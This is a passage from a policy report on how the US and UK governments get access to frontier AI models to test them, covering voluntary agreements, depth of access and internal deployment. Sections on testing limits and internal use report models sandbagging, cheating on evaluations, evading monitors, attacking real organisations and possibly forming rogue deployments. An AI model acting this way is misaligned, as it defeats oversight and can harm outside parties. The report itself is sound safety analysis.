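On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

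Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the commitment's four points: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company is to adopt controls that track what its models can do, check whether they behave as intended and stop them from hacking into systems. Internal staff need enough authority to make the controls work. An independent external auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board evaluates the internal and external reports.

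Trump called the document "morally binding". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so a company that breaks the commitment risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the document, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

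None of the four points, as reported, gives the government any new access. The auditors report to the company's own board, and no company promises to show officials a model, a test result or an audit. This is a missed opportunity, because the auditors would examine a company's internal controls on its models, which neither the CAISI agreements nor the 30-day review is known to cover. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If that committee could read the audits, the commitment would give the government access, but the accounts of the signing mention no such power.

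## How does Britain get access without a law or a home-grown American-scale lab?

The June 2026 executive order invites American developers to give their own government access first. Britain has to ask for access from abroad, because nearly all the developers whose models UK AISI wants to test are American and no British law obliges any of them to cooperate. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. UK AISI has still tested many of the leading models before their release, mostly by making itself useful to the companies. That worked fairly well until September 2026, when the White House asked two of the companies to hold back their new models.

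### A slow start

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A company could have kept that promise by giving Britain priority access to a model already on sale. The text that companies and governments agreed at Bletchley five months later was no firmer.

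Problems surfaced within months. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and how it would share the results. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were preparing to release new models without letting the institute test them first. Google DeepMind had come closest to giving early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

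Both sides had a point. Ministers had publicly announced access before anyone had settled what it meant. But the institute was only a few months old, and a developer weeks from a launch has good reason to hesitate over testers who can't say when they will finish.

Access improved that summer. The institute published its first results in May 2024, on five unnamed models, and in June Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Joint tests with the American institute followed in the autumn. Parliament had passed no law in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the institute had hired people and run some tests, so companies had a better idea of what they were agreeing to.

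Google DeepMind describes a smoother start than Politico does. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say it has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models. They don't say whether those tests took place before or after release, so their account is compatible with Politico's.

### The memoranda of 2025

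The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published memoranda with three developers in 2025. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) appeared on 14 February, the day the institute took its present name. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) on 11 December.

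Unlike the American memoranda, anyone can read these. Most of their content is about economic growth and public services.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No promise | No promise | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI |
| Information sharing | Use of the company's Economic Index, its data on how people use its models | A new technical information-sharing programme, which "may" follow | Exchange on capabilities and their effects, including signs of accelerating AI progress |
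| Research | Continued work with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Possible collaborations on safety research | Joint research on safety, security and the resilience of society |
| Public services | Exploring AI tools for online government information and services | Finding uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education technology | Exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
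| Science and infrastructure | Exploring scientific uses and a secure AI supply chain | Exploring a role in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres | Priority access for British scientists to tools such as AlphaGenome |
| Legal effect | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding; lasts 36 months; no financial commitments |

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum promises access to models, and the promise is loosely worded. The clause doesn't specify whose requests the institute's would take priority over, or what counts as "technical" access. It covers frontier models but doesn't mention unreleased ones. Google DeepMind could arguably honour it by giving the institute a fast connection to a model on launch day, which is far less than the institute seems to get in practice.

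The information clauses differ in how much they offer the government. Anthropic publishes its Economic Index, so its clause gives the government little that it couldn't download. OpenAI's programme might be valuable, but nearly everything in that section of the memorandum is something the partnership "may include". Google DeepMind's clause goes further, with a list that includes indicators of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. Some of the best evidence of acceleration would come from inside the company, such as how much research its models do there, but the clause doesn't mention internal use.

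All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning they don't affect any such contracts. Developers presumably want a binding confidentiality agreement before they share an unreleased model, so such contracts may well exist, but nobody outside the parties seems to know their terms. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda mention existing partnerships with the institute without describing their terms. Testing happens under those partnerships, so the published memoranda reveal less about access than they might seem to.

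Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with the AI Security Institute on the same day in December. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and work between the two teams. Isaac and Larter add that the company will share proprietary models. Early topics include how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and how AI affects the labour market. This memorandum doesn't appear to be public.

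DSIT's memorandum is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so Britain's best claim to a frontier lab of its own depends on an agreement with an American company.

### Why developers take part

A developer that refused the institute access would break no law, but it would lose a good testing team. The institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Several of its leaders came from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until recently, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which probably helps the institute persuade engineers there that a test is worth their time.

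The institute's work is useful to the companies too. A developer would much rather hear about a hole in its safeguards from the institute than from a criminal, and the published reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 models suggest that the institute does find such holes. The institute can also draw on the government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind seems to cooperate partly for the research itself. Its staff had already written with the institute's researchers about monitoring chains of thought before the two organisations signed an agreement on the subject.

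Britain also offers developers business. After Anthropic signed its memorandum, DSIT chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant's first task is to help people find work and training. In its announcement, Anthropic described the project as building on the memorandum. OpenAI's memorandum covers data centres and the use of its models across government, and OpenAI (2025) presented it as a partnership for economic growth.

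None of this shows that any company traded access for a contract. All three memoranda include wording meant to separate them from procurement, and under Google DeepMind's, taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for government work. But the same department runs the tests, buys the products and seeks the investment. When the UK government announced the Google DeepMind memorandum, it also credited a technology pact with the United States with helping to secure more than £24 billion of private investment in a single month. A minister who wanted to complain publicly about a developer's refusal to share a model would have to weigh that against the risk of losing investment, such as a new data centre.

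Reputation probably matters as well. A company can point to testing by a respected public institute when customers or legislators ask whether its models are safe. Once most of its rivals submit their models, a company also attracts attention by not doing so, as Anthropic did in September.

### The White House request

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model has relaxed safeguards and only approved partners can use it. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before the launch. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

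Nobody gave a clear reason at first. Anthropic's launch announcement said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

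A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also handles the lists of trusted partners under the June order. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment.

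A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim for a model that can find flaws in software, but a weaker reason to keep the model from UK AISI. The institute is a close ally's testing body, and finding weaknesses in the model's safeguards would help protect American networks too.

The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the testing of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, and Jones reports that UK AISI tested it that same week. American testers may have finished with Astra by then, which would mean OpenAI followed the policy. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

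The effect on the institute is clearest for Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. The effect is harder to judge for other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to these releases and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. Once those models were on sale, the institute could still use them as a customer. But it stood to lose access before launch, when a developer can fix problems more easily, and access to any version with fewer safeguards.

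Accounts differ on how forceful the White House was. Politico wrote that it had "asked" the companies, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them. No public document shows which is right, and no report mentions a legal instrument. The difference may have been small for Anthropic, which would probably take even a request seriously after June's export-control directive barred foreigners from two of its models.

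During the June episode, Keir Starmer's government lobbied for a British exemption from the Anthropic ban and failed. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) quotes Washington's answer as "zero chance". By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The September request extended that control from private customers to an allied government.

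### The reported reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters asked the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report and got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

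By then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for nearly six weeks, and nobody seems to have confirmed whether the institute received it. The terms of the reversal are unknown. The White House may have dropped its demand to go first, or it may have finished its own tests and let the companies proceed, in which case the next model could bring the same delay. There is some evidence that access has resumed. On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the dispute, so OpenAI was evidently giving the institute more than the public product again.

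In his summary of the Telegraph report, Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the list is accurate, a request from Washington had interrupted a British institute's testing of models from a lab headquartered in the same city.

None of the documents Britain had signed guaranteed it access to models. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 without departing from its memorandum, which contains no promise to share models. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access was not binding. The technology pact that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, includes a clause on partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. It covers measurement methods, a better understanding of the most advanced models and staff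 exchanges. The clause does not prevent either government from telling its companies to keep models from the other's testers.

A minister's lobbying restored Britain's access within a few weeks, but that dispute was over ordinary product launches. The same kind of appeal had failed in June, when Washington believed it was facing a security problem, and an emergency would be more like the June case.

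### The British bill that has not arrived

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, repeated the intention without naming a bill. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

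The Guardian reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying the AI bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. A few months later, it reported that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The government doesn't appear to have published either version, and UK AISI still has no legal right to access a model.

Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October 2026 that frontier developers can't be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected him to announce a much narrower legal change, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Companies running critical infrastructure, such as power companies, would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches to the government. The amendment would not require developers such as OpenAI to hand over their models.

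Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has made a bolder proposal. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would outlaw work on superintelligent AI in Britain, as Jones reports. The government would also have to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. Such monitoring would presumably require some right to inspect. But few private members' bills like Sobel's become law without government support. The bill would also apply to development in Britain, while most frontier development happens in the United States.

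Even the law that Kyle described might not have helped in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give developers a strong commercial reason to cooperate and to argue Britain's case in Washington. But that rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Requiring testing from any developer with a British office would cover more models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. However, a company facing a conflict between a British statute and an American export order could close its British office.

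A statute would help more in the ordinary case, where the developer is reluctant but its government doesn't object. In a dispute like the one in September, Britain would also need the US government to commit to not blocking the tests. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, has pledged to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safety standards. Reports of that pledge don't mention access to models.

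## How much of the model do government testers get, and does it change what they find?

As an ordinary customer, UK AISI could still use some of the models it missed in September 2026, but answering many of the questions governments care about requires deeper access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access gives the tester access to everything inside the system, including the weights, and grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. Negotiators need finer distinctions, so the table lists eight levels of access, roughly from least to most sensitive.

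| Access | What a tester can find out | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could get the model to do | Little, beyond an early look at an unreleased product |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | What the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards | A more dangerous version of the model to keep secure |
| Visible reasoning | How the model seems to have reached an answer, and sometimes whether it suspected a test | Text that rivals could use to train their own models |
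| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed | Chips, engineers' time and an altered model to guard |
| Details of the safeguards | Where the safeguards are likely to be weakest | A description that would help criminals if it leaked |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes while handling a request) | Whether the model represents something that its answers don't reveal | A special interface, and some risk that outsiders could reconstruct the model |
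| Weights, on the developer's machines | Nearly everything that technical analysis can show | Inspectors on site, or a secure way for them to run their own code |
| Weights, in government hands | The same, without the company seeing the tests or being able to stop them | A copy outside its control, which it can't take back |

### What the two institutes have had

UK AISI and CAISI have both had the first two levels of access. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should accept nothing less than the ability to query a system, because queries produce concrete evidence about that specific system and carry less risk than deeper access. NIST has said that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards, and UK AISI has reported using such models in individual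 tests.

The evidence on whether government testers can see a model's reasoning is indirect. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a UK AISI evaluation of the model's monitorability, or how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, typically by reading what the model writes as it reasons. UK AISI could hardly have tested that without seeing some of the reasoning. There seems to be no comparable public evidence about CAISI.

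Developers have also let testers study how their systems and safeguards work, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. In September 2025, UK AISI published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. It has since attacked frontier companies' internal monitors to look for weaknesses, and published early lessons in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the most explicit promise. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised to give designated US government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside the testers and "a significant compute allocation". The post doesn't specify whether the partners will see how the safeguards are designed or only be able to attack them.

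Much less public information is available about fine-tuning and activations. Neither institute seems to have reported fine-tuning an unreleased commercial model or using its activations. UK AISI has published research on "white box control", which uses a model's internals to keep it under control, so it probably has staff who could use activations if a developer offered access to them.

### What queries miss

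Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can prove that it has a weakness but can't prove that it has none. There are far too many possible requests to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying flaw.

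Access to the weights lets a tester replace some of the guessing with calculation. The tester picks a harmful output and computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would make that output more likely. The tester then changes the input in that direction and repeats. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but approximations work. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient attacks on an open model and then worked on the closed ones. This shows that the method is powerful, but also suggests that testers can get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

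Activations help testers learn what a model has picked up. One example in the paper is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. Suppose a tester worries that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. With queries, the tester can compare answers only for the examples that come to mind. With activations, the tester can train a small program to guess the user's politics from the numbers inside the model. If the program can't do this, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics, and the program's failure is stronger evidence than a batch of even-handed answers. Methods of this kind are imperfect, according to the paper.

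When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside tests of the leading closed models were almost entirely black-box, as far as the public knew. Removing safeguards for testing has addressed part of their complaint. SecureBio, a private evaluator that specialises in biological risks, tested several versions of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually clear evidence of how much removing safeguards can change a result.

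One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With full production safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. OpenAI also supplied versions without the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous biology requests. An early one refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%.

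A tester with only the production version would have recorded a perfect score and missed the problem. It mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. SecureBio also had a version with no biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on the same task. That score measures the model's ability, which can't be measured in the other two versions when they refuse.

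A study UK AISI published in October 2026 also offers some evidence on fine-tuning. It examined whether keeping dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models safer, and found that the filtering works but might not last once someone fine-tunes the model. Testers could have established the first finding with queries alone, but not the second.

### The argument over weights

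No published term of the American or British agreements gives a government model weights. NIST's press releases don't mention weights, and neither country's institute is publicly known to have received them for a closed model. But the American texts are secret, so a transfer could have happened without outsiders knowing.

NIST says the agreements support testing in classified settings, which may involve giving the government a copy of the model's weights. Classified networks are normally cut off from a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run inside the secure setting. It could run on a government computer that holds a copy of the weights, or through a service that the company operates in an approved data centre.

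The main argument against a transfer is that nobody can reverse a leak, and government computers aren't obviously safer than the company's. In July 2026, UK AISI described using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. The models helped uncover a misconfiguration, since fixed, that let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. One model found the attack for less than £150, and a foreign intelligence service could spend much more. The institute deserves credit for looking and publishing the result.

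Testing a dangerous model can go wrong even when the weights stay with the company. Later in 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests and examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. Nothing in its public summaries suggests that it held the model's weights.

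Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by arguing that testers rarely need a copy of the model. They describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the testers' code runs on the model indirectly and the weights never leave the developer's servers. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, apart from copying the model. A developer could also give testers a mock version to write their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model.

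The other option is to have testers work at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. The agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements would cover what the testers learn. According to the paper, a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly recruit from one another.

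These arrangements also carry a security risk, because someone may be able to reconstruct the model's weights if an interface returns the wrong combination of internal data. The paper therefore recommends a procedure for developers to contest particular requests. It also describes designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

For most purposes, leaving the weights on the developer's machines still seems better, since the government can do nearly all of the analysis and the company keeps control of the model. The strongest exception is classified work, because a company that hosts the tests may be able to see secret questions. The government could also keep using its own copy if the company stopped cooperating. But it would need the chips and engineers to run a frontier model, which would strain CAISI's small budget.

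In the meantime, governments can develop their testing methods on open-weight models, for which they already have every level of access. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't assume that their findings on open models apply to the strongest closed ones.

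### What the published tests found

In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November that year and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

They were still working together in July 2026, when UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The assessment came out weeks after the reported pause in CAISI's public reports, so the pause may not have covered work that Britain published. American officials may also have been less worried about a report on a weaker foreign model.

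The most informative numbers on American models come from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

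OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish it, although the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The same article reported UK AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a model meant only to be better at programming may need a cyber test as much as one built for hacking.

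The institute's hardest range is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route and had stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

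GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

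UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The results support OpenAI's conclusion that both models reach "Critical", the top tier of its scale for cyber risk, so outsiders no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons why the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The test is therefore better evidence of how the models move around inside a network than of how they break in. The institute plans to test the two separately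 in the next version.

### What a short test can't settle

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. At the median of 15.4 hours each, 12 consecutive runs would take about 185 hours, nearly twice the testing period, so some presumably overlapped. That left little opportunity to use one result to change the next test. The institute could still learn a lot because it had already built the range, whereas a team that had to design its test after receiving the model would have been much worse off.

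A short test makes failures especially hard to interpret. A model that breaks into a network has shown it can do so, however briefly the testers had access to it, but if it fails, they may have stopped too early. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. As Thesis9 notes, the institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompts.

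The model can also change after the test. UK AISI examined a slightly different version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the one customers got. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards on riskier cybersecurity requests for the launch. That change presumably made the product safer, but a change that made it less safe could also go unnoticed unless somebody tests the final version. SecureBio was better placed to notice such a change because it received updated versions during its testing. It got its first versions on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and received updated launch candidates on 6 November, which gave it a week to check them before its final report.

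Even a modest update can affect a capability score. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version. Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

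Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but that no longer looks safe to assume. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can do this could probably also work out that it is being tested.

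A model might then do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. The same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so it evidently didn't hold back much there. If it had failed, the institute would have had trouble telling whether it was unable to do the task or was sandbagging.

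Deeper access would probably help most with detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model's written reasoning sometimes contains signs that it has identified a possible test, and fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability that the model had not shown. In a paper published in December 2025, UK AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Testers who can only query a model cannot use any method that depends on its internals or on retraining it.

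Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, so testers have to read through what it did as well as count its successes.

Safeguard tests have a similar problem, because testers can miss a bypass that exists. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. By 12 June, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around them. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, since much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company also acknowledges that making any model fully resistant to such bypasses is probably impossible.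 In February, UK AISI had published an automated technique for producing bypasses that work across many kinds of request, even against the best-defended systems.

To judge a reassuring result, a reader needs to know which version of the model the testers had, for how long, and with what access. Casper and colleagues make disclosure of access and methods one of their two main conclusions. SecureBio checks its reports against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent assessments, and UK AISI disclosed both the missing safeguards and the setup error in its Zero Energy tests. The American record is much less informative. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic didn't say in its post how long CAISI tested them or how much access it had.

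## Can a government see what happens inside the company?

UK AISI and CAISI can start testing a model only when its developer sends it to them, so they cannot test models a company keeps to itself. There is no public evidence that any government regularly learns which internal models exist or what staff do with them. The closest look any outsider has had probably came in autumn 2026, when a private evaluator spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

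### Why a release date is a poor trigger

A company can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months. The review created in June 2026 begins at most 30 days before trusted partners get a model. A model kept in-house as long as GPT-4 could therefore be in use for about five months before the government saw it, unless the developer chose to share it earlier.

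Some models may never be released. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could be more valuable to its developer if used internally than if sold, and that selling it would also give competitors access to it. They expected companies to release less as a result. That remains a forecast, because the leading developers still release new models every few weeks or months.

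Even when a model is released, the version that staff use may be quite different. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, while a customer's chatbot can't do any of this on the company's servers. Developers can also change internal systems continuously because no customer needs a stable version, so a test result may soon be out of date.

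These differences matter most when the model does AI research. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor could poison the training data or plant a backdoor. Government testers might examine the successor before release, but it would already be compromised, and ordinary queries tend to miss backdoors.

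Officials can also learn about a public model's faults from users, journalists and rival companies, but none of them can try an internal model.

### What officials would need to know

The most basic record would list the models in use inside the company, their test results, and the date each became available to most staff. Stix and colleagues propose that developers write a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety measures) before internal use begins, and show it to selected government agencies. Developers already write these cards for public releases, so the extra work should be manageable.

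Officials would also need to know what each model is allowed to do. One company might let its model suggest code, while another lets an equally capable model approve code, start training runs and edit the software that monitors it. The second company is taking a much bigger risk, but both models would get the same score on a capability test. Stix and colleagues want companies to share their internal usage policies, which set out who can use a model and under what restrictions.

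Measuring the speed of research is harder. A government would need test scores for internal models over time, along with figures for computing power and staff, to work out whether progress is accelerating and whether AI is the cause.

Incidents, including near misses, can also stay hidden inside a company. The public learned about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents partly because the victim was another company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, outsiders might have heard nothing. A company also can't report an incident that it fails to notice. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. At OpenAI, METR found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) had no monitoring when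 METR's work began. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of all this, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers. They suggest that governments could offer something in return, such as help protecting data centres or access to energy. Like Wasil and colleagues, they want emergency plans written in advance.

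### METR's pilot at four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and about the pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

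METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). They didn't yet have the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. An evaluator could hardly have reached this conclusion from the released products alone, because it depends on what the agents are allowed to do inside the company and who is watching them.

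METR acknowledges that any company could leave its pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then quit. Companies could also remove any non-public detail, and METR noted the removal only when it considered the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A government that relies on voluntary access would face some of the same pressure.

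### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

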